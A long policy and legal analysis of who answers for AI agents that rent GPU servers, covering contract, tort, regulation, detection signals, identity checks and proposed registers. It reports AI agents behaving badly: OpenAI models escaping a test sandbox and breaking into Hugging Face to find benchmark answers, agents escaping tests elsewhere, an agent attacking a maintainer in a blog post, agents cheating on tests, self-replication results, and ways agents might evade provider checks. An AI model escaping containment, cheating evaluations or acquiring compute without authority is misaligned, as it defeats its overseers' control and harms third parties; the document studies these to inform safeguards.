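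In the ruling, the judges also treated the user as the one who acts. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an AI browser. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman wonders what the decision means for those users, since Amazon might now pursue them instead of Perplexity.

### Harm done with a rented server

Suppose the transcription company's agent picks up hidden instructions from a web page and uses its server to knock a payroll firm offline for a day. The payroll firm has no contract with the transcription company, the host or the agent's developer, so it has to sue in tort.

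The victim of an attack from an agent's server would most likely claim negligence, which means showing that somebody owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused its loss. American judges sometimes use the formula B < P × L, under which a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less (B) than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If blocking the server's unnecessary outgoing traffic would have taken $100 of a founder's time, and there was a one in 500 chance of a $100,000 attack, the expected loss was $200 and she should have blocked the traffic. Nobody can estimate these numbers well for agents yet, and published incidents will keep changing what counts as reasonable.

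The company might reply that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Blycha and colleagues argue that this defense shouldn't help the company, because courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen exactly how it happened. Agents have exceeded their instructions often enough for a company to expect some trouble. A separate obstacle for the payroll firm is that American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

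Poor supervision would be relevant evidence. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library describes an agent that attacked him in a blog post after he turned down its code. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack. He had mostly sent the agent short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". A lawyer could use these replies to support his claim that he didn't intend the harm, or to suggest that he wasn't supervising the agent.

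Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make them liable automatically. The payroll firm would still have to prove its case, and the company could still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was at fault.

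Vicarious liability would suit the payroll firm better, because it makes employers pay for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. But it applies only when an employee or other human agent committed the wrong. A court could extend it to AI agents by analogy, reasoning that a business shouldn't escape liability by replacing a worker with software. The instrument theory is an obstacle to that extension, so a company may be better protected from liability for its AI agent's wrongs than for its employees'. Courts have been more willing to treat a software company as somebody's agent. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal judge allowed a claim to proceed that a firm selling AI screening tools had acted as an agent of the employers who used them.

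Under strict liability, a defendant pays for certain harms even if it was careful. American courts apply it to defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Renting one GPU is not abnormally dangerous. Whether software counts as a product is still disputed, though a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI proceed in 2025.

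The European Union has settled that point in its new product liability directive, which covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts may presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale.

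The directive would help few victims of a misused server. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. They cannot claim for property or data used only for professional purposes. The payroll firm would get nothing, and neither would a customer who wanted compensation for an agent's cloud bill. If the agent destroyed a family's photo archive, the family might succeed in a claim against the agent's developer. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

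### Answering to a regulator

A regulator normally pursues whoever had the legal duty, and software has none. If the transcription company's agent rents a server for a buyer in Iran, OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, could penalise both the company and the host, even if neither knew where the buyer was. OFAC usually treats honest mistakes more leniently. The host can make the company promise to repay any fine, but the host would still be liable to OFAC.

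Crimes usually require knowledge or intent, which protects a company when its agent does something nobody wanted. This requirement gives less protection to someone who tells an agent to make money and avoids finding out how, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The export rule of November 2026 applies a similar principle to data centers that don't look into who owns their customers.

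### User, developer or provider

Economists who study liability often recommend placing it on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For the bill, that is usually the user, who chose to run the agent, gains from it, and can set a spending limit in a few minutes. A limit could have saved the DN42 operator thousands of dollars. The user is also the easiest party to find if the agent has a named owner. HYPR, which gave the earlier account of an agent using an engineer's login, now sells a system that assigns every agent a human supervisor. According to Smith, high-risk actions need the supervisor's signed approval, which would also be good evidence in a dispute.

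But a user can't set a limit that the provider doesn't offer. If billing data is a day late and the account has no hard cap, the provider could prevent a runaway bill more easily than any customer. This is a reasonable argument for making providers bear charges above a limit the customer asked for.

Users can do little to prevent other kinds of harm. A six-person company can't inspect a language model or test whether planted text will mislead it. The developer can, and if it has to pay for accidents, it can include the cost in its price. Developers reply that they sell a general tool and can't foresee every use. That argument is stronger when someone has removed the safeguards from a downloaded model than when the developer runs the model itself and sees every request. Blycha and colleagues describe a case that tests developers' duties, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*,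 filed on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models.

The host's main advantage is that it can switch off the server. Making it pay for every attack would make it an insurer for customers it barely knows, and it would probably respond by refusing small or unusual customers. A duty that begins when somebody reports an attack seems fairer, because ignoring a clear report for two days is the host's own failure and switching off one server costs it little.

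Strict liability for users would also affect how many agents people run. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care with a thousand agents pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to run fewer. Strict liability would make it pay for those accidents. Blycha and colleagues, who propose a legal registry for agents, warn that strict liability would discourage people from using agents at all unless there is a practical way to manage and insure this exposure. Strict liability also doesn't help victims when the defendant has no money, which is one reason some people propose compulsory insurance or deposits.

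### Liability in the four cases

The table applies these rules to the transcription company's rental. The harm column is the least certain, because it depends on the facts and the country.

| | Who owes the bill | Who answers for harm | Who answers to a regulator | Whom a claimant can probably reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: authorised agent** | The company | The company if it ordered the harm or was careless; the developer if a defect or its own carelessness caused it | The company for its conduct; the host for its own checks | The company |
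| **B: agent exceeds its authority** | The company, unless the host knew or should have known of the error | The same parties, and anyone who misled the agent | The same, though lack of intent may rule out a crime | The company |
| **C: hidden principal** | The shell company, or the person behind a false name | The hidden principal, usually for deliberate harm | The hidden principal; the host if it skipped a required check | The host, until someone finds the principal |
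| **D: no principal** | Possibly nobody | The releaser if careless; the developer as in case A; the host if it ignored a warning | The releaser, for breaches before or during release; the host for its own checks | The releaser if records survive; otherwise the host and the agent's wallet |

Cases A and B have almost the same entries, so a host that only wants to be paid can mostly ignore the difference between them. This helps explain why providers have been slow to ask what an agent's principal allowed. In case C the law is clear enough, but the claimant has nobody to serve papers on.

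In case D, the host may not even have a contract. UETA and Article 7 both attribute an order to someone who uses the software, and nobody is using this agent any more. The host can probably keep whatever the agent paid in advance. If the host let the agent run up a bill, it may have to write off the debt.

A victim's most promising defendant is whoever released the agent. If a founder gives an agent a wallet and then destroys her means of controlling it, the release looks careless, because anyone could foresee that she wouldn't be able to stop it. In California, AB 316 would bar her from arguing in her defense that the agent acted autonomously. A court might also borrow the rule for wild animals, under which the owner of an escaped tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. A company that ordered a shutdown but missed a copy is in a better position, because it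 may have taken reasonable care and a victim would have to show which precaution it neglected.

Both claims weaken over time. After two years the agent may have rewritten its own code, switched to another model and made copies that made further copies. The person who released it would argue that these later events, not her decision, caused the harm. That argument is weak if the agent was built to copy itself, but the victim still has to connect the copy that did the damage to the original. The public ledger might help if each copy got its first money from its parent's wallet.

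The developer is easier to find but harder to hold liable. Publishing an agent's code doesn't usually make someone liable for what a stranger does with it, and a victim would have to show that the code itself was defective or carelessly written. A disclaimer in an open-source licence doesn't bind victims, who never agreed to it. A business that publishes the agent and also earns money by renting servers to it, as Conway does, would find it harder to argue that it only wrote the code. If the agent runs on a downloaded model, the model's developer may be abroad and not know the agent exists.

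When neither can be found or blamed, the victim can still ask an American court to order the stablecoin issuer to seize the tokens in the agent's wallet. But an agent that barely covers its server costs won't have much to seize, so the victim bears the loss.

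## Telling authorised agents from unauthorised ones

A host has to decide what to do while the server is still running, whereas courts can settle an agent's debts and damages months later. The host needs to know whether the agent is staying within its principal's limits (case A), has exceeded them (case B), works for someone who is hiding (case C) or works for nobody (case D). No single signal separates all four, but several together can often expose case B and sometimes case C. Case D is harder to detect, partly because such agents are probably so rare that most of the customers flagged by even a good test would be honest.

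### Five signals

A provider could have up to five kinds of evidence: the principal's verified identity, a delegation credential (the signed record of what the agent may do), the account's payment history, the behaviour of its servers, and the principal's reply when the provider asks about an order.

| | B: agent exceeds its authority | C: hidden principal | D: no principal | Why it may cast doubt on case A |
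|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verified principal** | No help, since the name is right | Exposes a false name, but not a shell company with genuine papers | Exposes an agent with nobody to verify, unless it uses a person's identity or an old account | Honest people sometimes fail identity checks |
| **Delegation credential** | Exposes an order outside the limits, but not misuse of the server | Helps only if the issuer checked who controls the company | Helps only if the issuer refuses agents without a principal | Most honest agents have none |
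| **Payment history** | Exposes a sudden jump in spending | Exposes a stolen card once its owner complains | Little help while the bills get paid | New customers have no history |
| **Server behaviour** | Exposes attacks and runaway orders | Exposes attacks | Exposes attacks | Honest work can look strange |
| **Principal's reply** | Exposes the excess, if the principal knows about it | No help, since the principal confirms the order | Silence is a clue, unless the agent can answer the message itself | People miss messages |

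Only the principal knows everything it allowed, so its reply is the best evidence in case B. A credential records only the permissions that someone wrote down. For example, if the transcription company's agent rents the one server it is allowed to rent and uses it to copy a competitor's website, the host would have to ask the founder whether she wanted that.

A host can tell little from a server's behaviour about who is behind it, but it can stop an attack without knowing that. Most misuse is harder to spot than an attack. According to Cross, the agent in the DN42 incident began with five machines, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 gigabytes of memory. Plenty of AWS customers rent machines of that size. The repeated deployments were a better clue, but AWS could not have known that the whole job needed only one cheap server.

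An agent in case D might pay its bills on time, run a downloaded model and earn money by programming. Its payments and servers would look much like those of a small software business, so the provider would have to notice that there was nobody to verify or that nobody answered. Sellers that accept a wallet as the whole account have no way to notice this. Even a provider that checks its customers would have to check again, or contact the founder, to discover that the agent was now alone.

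### An agent in somebody else's account

The four cases assume that the account belongs to the agent's principal. In July 2026, an agent got computing power from an account that belonged to someone else. OpenAI was testing its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with the models' safety refusals reduced. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's answers. They launched the attack from Modal, a compute provider.

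One of Modal's customers had published a web address through which anyone could run code in the customer's sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running programs. Modal's chief technology officer said that nobody had hacked the company itself. Hugging Face later amended its account to make clear that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI said the agent used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts, each at a different service. It relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the other two. TechSpot counts the Modal customer's account among the four, although Modal describes an opening that required no credentials.

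A stricter identity check at sign-up would not have helped Modal, because it would have confirmed the name of a real customer who had allowed access without a credential, while the agent's principal was a different company. Payment history would have been just as misleading. Requiring a credential for every request would have blocked the agent's access through the Modal customer, but not its access to the accounts it entered with valid credentials.

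The incident is closest to case B, because OpenAI was an identifiable principal whose agent had gone far beyond its task. But OpenAI was not the customer in the host's records. If the host had asked that customer "Is this your agent?", the customer would have truthfully said no, and the host still wouldn't have known who the principal was.

Finding the principal also took time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause, according to Cyber Daily. The Record considers it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not analysed it first.

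OpenAI is not the only principal to have learned late what its agents did. In *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, Simonnet counts four organisations that have reported agents escaping from tests and compromising other people's systems. He writes that Anthropic and Meta did not detect their own incidents, which came to light through a later review of 141,000 test runs and a warning from a testing partner. Simonnet works for a company that sells AI security products, but the incidents suggest that a provider shouldn't treat a principal's first report of nothing unusual as conclusive. A six-person transcription firm can miss what its agents are doing, since some of the best-equipped AI companies have.

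### Missing and valid credentials

A host can currently learn almost nothing from a missing delegation credential. Suppose agents have opened 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are unauthorised, and that one honest agent in five has a credential while no unauthorised agent does. About 800,000 accounts would then lack a credential, and one in 8,000 of those would be unauthorised, which is barely different from the one in 10,000 among all accounts. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

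The result changes once credentials are common. If 99% of honest agents have one, and half of the unauthorised agents have one too, then about 10,049 accounts lack a credential, and 50 of them, or about one in 200, are unauthorised. A host still shouldn't refuse all 10,049, because nearly all of them are honest. But it could ask them for a credential, which should be easy to supply by then, and look more closely at those that can't produce one.

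It may be a long time before hosts can expect every agent to have its own credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million logins and keys belonging to software in companies, which found 144 of them for every human identity. Firms would first have to work out which of these belong to agents, and on whose behalf those agents act.

A valid credential is stronger evidence, but someone may have stolen it. The agent that broke into Hugging Face used a stolen credential to enrol 181 devices in the company's internal network.

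The principal may also have been deceived. A fraudster could pose as a veterinary chain, hire the transcription company to process recordings and supply software that attacks other computers. The founder would sign a credential for the server in good faith, and she would confirm the order if the host phoned her. Her identity, signature and answer would all be genuine, so the host might discover the attacks only from the server's traffic.

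Other principals take part knowingly. Banks have long dealt with "money mules", people who let criminals use their accounts, often for a fee. A mule for compute could pass an identity check, sign a credential and then hand over access to a hidden buyer or to an agent with a wallet. The host would then have a formally accountable customer, which is of some use because the police can question the mule and a court can make him pay. But if an agent in case D had hired him through a website, he might know nothing about it except the address that his fee came from.

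### Rare agents and false alarms

Suppose a provider has a check that catches 90% of unauthorised agents and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among the same illustrative million accounts, it catches 90 of the 100 unauthorised agents and misses ten. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 accounts, which is 9,999 honest customers. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are correct, or about one in 112. The provider's staff would need more than 2,500 hours to look into them all at fifteen minutes each.

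The reason is that honest agents vastly outnumber unauthorised ones in the example. The effect of a check is easiest to calculate with odds:

*odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of unauthorised accounts flagged ÷ share of honest accounts flagged)*

The odds start at 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The check multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, which gives 90 to 9,999.

Failing a second check with the same error rates multiplies the odds that an account is unauthorised by 90 again, raising them to 8,100 to 9,999, if the two checks' errors are independent. An account that fails both checks is therefore unauthorised about 45% of the time. If the provider instead raised an alarm when an account failed either check, it would catch more unauthorised agents but produce far more false alarms.

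| | Unauthorised accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Chance that a flagged account is unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One check** | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| **Two independent checks, account fails both** | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| **Two independent checks, account fails either** | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| **Two overlapping checks, account fails both** | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The last row assumes that half of the honest customers who fail the first check also fail the second. Such overlap could easily happen. If a bank verifies the founder's passport and relies on that to issue her agent's credential, the passport and the credential amount to one check. A company that is new, foreign and pays in an unusual way might also fail several tests for the same innocent reasons. An identity check and a traffic monitor are a better pair, because a blurry passport photo doesn't affect the traffic a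 server sends.

Checks can also miss the same cases. A well-funded hacking group that can fool one identity check can probably fool another, so using both and acting when either raises an alarm would catch fewer than the 99 in the table.

The figure of 100 matters more than any of this, and it is only a guess. It might be reasonable for case D, but case B is surely much more common, because agents often misread instructions and overspend. If 10,000 of the million agents had exceeded their authority, the same single check would raise 9,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, which a provider could find useful. So it makes sense to design checks mainly for agents that exceed their authority, and to treat the same alarm as very weak evidence that an agent has no principal.

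### How accurate identity checks are

Real identity checks may wrongly fail far more than 1% of honest people. In a typical remote check, someone photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software judges whether the document is genuine and the faces match. In a study published in 2024, researchers working with the US General Services Administration tested five commercial products on 3,991 volunteers. One product wrongly failed about 10.5% of genuine users, plus or minus 4.5 percentage points, and performed evenly across demographic groups. The others either did worse overall or performed unevenly. One rejected Black volunteers and those with darker skin more often.

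At a 10.5% failure rate, about 105,000 of the million account holders in the example would fail the first attempt despite being honest. Most would presumably try again or ask a human for help, so the provider wouldn't lose all of them. But the failures would take up support time, and because the products perform unevenly, they would burden some customers more than others.

The study tested honest people, so it doesn't show how many impostors would pass. The 2025 identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, allow automated document checks to accept up to 10% of false documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. A system that just met those limits would catch 90% of forgeries, the same share as in the example, but with ten times as many false alarms.

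Neither figure measures the chance of catching an unauthorised agent. A mule with his own passport should pass every time, and so should the founder, whose agent may exceed its instructions an hour later. The check is most useful against a case C principal who relies on forged documents, or a case D agent that has no human to put in front of the camera. Even then, it shows only that a suitable person was present at sign-up.

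### Tests of what agents can do

The number of case D agents a provider should expect depends partly on whether AI systems can obtain compute and keep themselves running. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built RepliBench to test this. Its simplified tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the know-your-customer checks needed for financial services.

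The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 tasks. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and compute, the stages where a provider's identity checks apply, and struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and stay there.

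These results are out of date, since models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. They also come from controlled conditions. A real agent would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing, and the UK AI Security Institute thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage this. It had found no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself. The tests showed that models had a growing share of the necessary skills, though not that agents were already renting servers for themselves. Those skills are a reason not to treat a completed sign-up form as proof that a human was involved.

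METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, investigated whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make it highly robust.

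According to its June 2026 progress report, METR also found that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. But an AI company investigating its own systems has an advantage over a GPU host, because it owns the machines and can read its agents' logs and reasoning. A host sees a few servers and some encrypted traffic, and a group of agents spread over ten hosts might never look large to any of them.

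METR acknowledges that the study had limits. Any company could have withdrawn quietly before approving the release of its private information, or redacted what it didn't want published. The findings cover models from early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

An agent might take computing power without permission even if it has no desire for freedom. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, developers train models to pursue their tasks very aggressively, so an agent might take extra compute to finish the job. METR saw agents routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. The Hugging Face attack fits this explanation, since the models were trying to get the answers to a test. If this is the usual cause, most unauthorised purchases will come from agents that have a principal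 and go too far in doing what it asked.

Newer models are not necessarily better behaved. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Simulations can't establish how often this would happen in ordinary use, but the result is a reason not to assume that case B will become rarer as models improve.

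Controls on renting might not stop an agent that tried to spread. Many companies rent out servers with eight H100s, and a determined buyer could also use small resellers, buy chips or break into somebody's account. For these controls to work, every seller would have to make roughly the same checks, and none of those checks would have kept the OpenAI agent out of Modal.

The size of the best models helps providers somewhat. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a 5-terabyte model would need eight closely connected servers just to load one copy. Fewer companies rent out clusters like that, and they usually know their customers better. This protection shrinks as smaller models become more capable.

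### What a provider can do when in doubt

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be correct and on what the response would cost an honest customer. If *p* is the chance that the account is unauthorised, *L* the loss that stopping it would prevent, and *C* the cost of interrupting honest work, a provider should act when

*p × L > (1 − p) × C*

After one failed check in the example, *p* is 0.9%, so the loss has to be at least 111 times the cost of the interruption. If the host deletes the transcription company's server and ruins its $150 training job, it should expect to prevent about $16,700 of harm. Training programs normally save their progress, so pausing the server and keeping the disk might cost the company only an hour of GPU time, about $3, plus some delay and annoyance. Leaving out the delay and annoyance, preventing about $330 of harm would justify the pause.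 After two independent failed checks, the loss needs to be only 1.2 times the cost.

The provider can therefore start with small, reversible steps and go further only if the evidence gets stronger. If the company's agent suddenly asks for twenty servers at three in the morning, the provider could leave the first one running and hold the other nineteen. It could also lower the spending limit or restrict outgoing traffic to the addresses that the training job needs, and an honest customer might not notice any of these limits until later that morning.

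Next, the host should contact the principal in a way that the agent can't intercept. An agent that manages the founder's mailbox could answer an email itself, perhaps without intending to deceive, because answering routine messages is part of its job. It is better to call a phone number that the company gave before the trouble started. The host should describe what the agent did and ask whether the founder wanted it. Asking "Is this your account?" would not distinguish case A from case B, because the answer is yes in both.

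If the customer doesn't answer, the host has learned only a little, since she may be on a plane. A reasonable host would set a deadline based on the risk, such as a day for an odd but harmless order, and pause the servers if nobody responds by then. It shouldn't wait if a server is already attacking someone. It also has to block the agent's access credential, because an agent that can still use the account might start another server.

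Before deleting anything, the host should copy the disk, since deleting a rented server often deletes its disk too. It should also save the records of orders, payments, IP addresses and network traffic, along with any credentials the agent presented. Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail because it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its records. It first tried leading commercial AI models for this analysis, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it needed to examine, so it used a model it ran itself. A provider that expects to investigate agents might want to have such a model ready.

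American authorities can require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and can extend this for another 90, while they seek a court order or other legal process. This doesn't help if the provider has already deleted the records. Storing records for longer reduces the privacy of honest customers, so it makes more sense to keep detailed records for accounts that have triggered a serious alarm than for everyone.

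Whom the host should notify depends on what it has found. It should tell the victim of an attack first. If the agent was using a stranger's account, the account's owner needs to know so that they can change their passwords and keys. An orchestrator or reseller may be able to reach the buyer when the host can't, and the company whose model the agent uses may be able to cut the agent off everywhere at once. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would notify the owners of the affected services directly, according to Fortune.

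The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids cloud companies that serve the public from disclosing the contents of customers' files without consent or legal process, except in emergencies. It gives them more freedom to share records such as account names and IP addresses with other companies, although their contracts and foreign privacy laws may restrict this.

Hosts that warn each other could catch an agent that moves between them, but they would also spread mistakes. If a host warned its competitors about every account that failed a single check, more than 99% of those warnings would concern honest customers. A company that failed one identity check because of a bad photograph could lose its servers at every host. A host should therefore wait for better evidence and pass on what it saw, such as "this account sent attack traffic on Tuesday", so that the others can judge it.

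## Proposed rules for agent customers and their costs

To reach an agent's principal at any hour, a host needs a phone number for a real person or company. None of the ways agents now open accounts guarantees that the host will have one. Governments, researchers and standards bodies have suggested five main remedies. The table shows who would carry out each remedy and which cases it helps with: an agent that exceeds its authority (B), a hidden principal (C) or no principal (D).

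| Design | Who must do what | Where it helps | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verified account holder** | The provider, or an orchestrator it trusts, checks a person or company before an agent gets an account | C, against false names; D | In force for cloud customers in India and China; proposed in the US for foreign customers |
| **Agent register** | Whoever runs an agent registers it, and providers refuse unregistered agents | D; B, if the entry includes the agent's limits | Draft law in Vietnam; tests in Estonia; otherwise only argued for |
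| **Compute threshold** | The provider adds up each customer's computing and investigates the largest | C, for large training runs | In force only in the US export rule; Egan and Heim argue for a wider scheme |
| **Deposit or insurance** | The buyer puts up money or buys cover | B; D, while the money lasts | Only argued for |
| **Voluntary standards** | Developers, users and providers adopt common methods | B | Singapore has published a framework; the US project is still in planning |

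### Checking every buyer or only the largest

Suppose the transcription company's agent finds a new GPU host during the night and orders its usual server, one H100 for two days at $150. If the law requires a verified holder for every account, the host has to wait for one before providing the server. In the morning a founder photographs her passport, uploads the company's registration and names its owners. The host then has an accountable customer, and training starts perhaps seven hours late.

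Under a compute threshold, the server starts at once, without anyone waking the founder. Egan and Heim suggest a threshold near the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs, and in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* they mention 10²⁵ operations as a typical figure. The company's two-day job is about 58,000 times too small to reach that figure.

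The next table compares the two rules for larger orders, again assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip.

| What the agent rents | Verified account holder | Threshold of 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| **One H100 for two days** | Waits until the host has checked the company | Starts at once, at 0.002% of the threshold |
| **Twenty H100s for a month, against instructions** | Starts at once if the host has already checked the company | Starts at once, at 0.5% |
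| **800 H100s at one host, for an agent with no principal** | The host refuses, unless the agent uses somebody's identity | Reaches the threshold after 145 days |
| **The same 800 spread over ten hosts** | Each host refuses, with the same exception | Reaches the threshold at each host after four years |

Neither rule catches the twenty servers, because the host knows the right company and the order is small by the standards of AI training. The threshold also does little about an agent that nobody directs. Egan and Heim would have providers watch for customers who reach 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who passes it without completing the identity check. They expect most customers to be far below the threshold or far above it, and point out that anyone spending tens of millions of dollars usually negotiates with a sales team. This reasonably describes companies that train large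 models, but their proposal excludes the computing used to run finished models, which is mostly what a spreading agent would need.

Better training methods achieve the same results with less computing, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an expert panel revise it, for example by lowering it when a new model matches an older one's test results with fewer operations. The European Commission can already change the threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote in Parliament.

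Customers can also split their orders across providers. Egan and Heim want providers to share customer information, perhaps through private set intersection, which lets two companies identify the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. American competitors who share customer data risk breaking antitrust law, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance first. They take some encouragement from an official statement that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust problems.

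The main objection to checking every customer is the expense. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. They expect their own scheme to be cheap because it would involve only a few large providers and customers, an advantage that disappears if providers must check the identity of everyone who rents a five-dollar server. Supporters of universal checks can reply that a company needs to be checked only once, rather than by every host. If the transcription company's bank had issued it a reusable credential, the agent could have presented that credential during the night without any delay.

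The two rules also combine well. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all customers and thorough ones above the threshold. A provider could add a step in between, letting a new customer rent one GPU with a payment card but verifying the company before it rents several. The founder's agent would then get its first server immediately, but the other nineteen would have to wait until she completed the company's verification. An agent in case D could still avoid this check by renting one server from each of many hosts.

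### Registering the agent itself

Blycha and colleagues would require agents to be registered before they can do business, as companies, cars and ships are. In their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an agent's register entry links it to a legal person and to signed documents that set out what it may do. Software attached to the agent checks each important action against those documents beforehand, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to the responsible person. A host can run similar software to check the agent's authority.

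If the transcription company's agent tried to rent twenty servers, this software would stop the order or ask a founder. If the company dissolved, the agent's credential would eventually expire and every participating host would refuse it service. A copy of the agent would need its own entry under the original's, with no wider powers. Every entry must have a clear owner, so an agent in case D could not join the register. A shell company could still join unless the registrar investigated who controlled it.

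An obvious objection is that the agents people worry about most won't register, because they can go to hosts that don't ask for registration or take over machines without renting them. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 study by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers on a test network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. Blycha and colleagues concede that a register does not stop break-ins, but reply that an agent also needs to buy and sell things, and each business that refuses unregistered agents leaves it with fewer places to do so.

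They add that any business can adopt this rule on its own, and report that some leading banks already block other companies' agents because the banks can't tell what the customer authorised. A bank can do this without much harm to its business, but a small GPU host that did it today would lose nearly all its agent customers to competitors.

Unlike a check on account holders, a register of agents also gives agents a reason to pass for people, for example by using an engineer's login, because it applies only to agents. Otsuka and colleagues add that nobody can enforce one identity per running copy of an agent without tying it to hardware.

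The evidence for AULA is still thin. Blycha and colleagues describe its protections as design claims that need formal specification, and they have not yet reported results from their supercomputer simulations. Nooriam, the company that developed and maintains the two open protocols behind AULA, could gain if governments adopt the design.

Some governments are moving toward identifying or registering AI systems. A draft law that went before Vietnam's National Assembly in October 2026 would give software an electronic identity that can be linked to its owner's. Estonia is testing identity codes for AI, and China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer and declared abilities. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of certain high-risk systems, but the database records each system's supplier rather than its users, and it probably doesn't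 cover most agents.

### Putting up money instead of a name

According to Blycha and colleagues, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes three levels of registration for agents. The lowest gives an agent an identifier, the middle one records its function and the party responsible for it, and the highest adds a surety bond, which is money that a claimant can collect if the agent causes harm. Werbach's bond supplements identification. A more radical idea is to replace identification with a bond, since a host might not care who its customer is if somebody has already set aside money for the damage, but the calculations do not support it.

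A deposit deters a deliberate attacker only if

*chance of losing the deposit × size of the deposit > gain from the attack*

If an attacker expects to make $5,000 from a rented server and the host catches half of such attacks, the deposit must exceed $10,000 to deter the attack. At 10% annual interest, leaving $10,000 with the host for the two-day job and another 60 days for complaints to arrive would cost the transcription company about $170. This is more than the rental, and the company would also risk the host keeping the deposit unfairly. A wealthy hacking group could pay the deposit more easily than a student could.

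Insurance spreads the risk, so nobody has to set aside the whole sum. But an insurer needs to know how likely an accident is, and nobody has good figures for agents. A fair premium would be $200 if the company's agent had a one in 500 chance of causing $100,000 of damage, as in the earlier negligence example, but only $2 if the chance were one in 50,000. Insurers also normally refuse to pay for harm that a customer causes on purpose, which excludes much of case C. Compulsory schemes can get around this by paying the victim first and then claiming the money back from the culprit. Britain's motor insurers jointly fund compensation for people injured by untraceable drivers, and compute providers could fund something similar for case D.

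An insurer would want to know whom it was insuring, so somebody would still have to identify the buyer. That may be acceptable, since the host could take a policy number and leave the name with the insurer. An anonymous deposit is more worrying because an agent with enough money and no principal could pay it. The victim would get some money, but there would be nobody to order the agent's other copies to stop. Deposits therefore make more sense as an extra safeguard, or for purchases so small that an identity check would cost more than any likely harm.

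### Standards that companies may choose to follow

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to extend their identity systems to agents so that they can track what each agent does and establish who is accountable for it.

In May 2026 Singapore also convened researchers, AI companies and officials, who included "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, each agent has a unique identifier and non-transferable credentials that are limited in scope and time. The group divides the work among four parties.

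| Party | Duty | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | Supply verifiable facts about the model and announce important changes | The developer announces an update that could change how the agent behaves |
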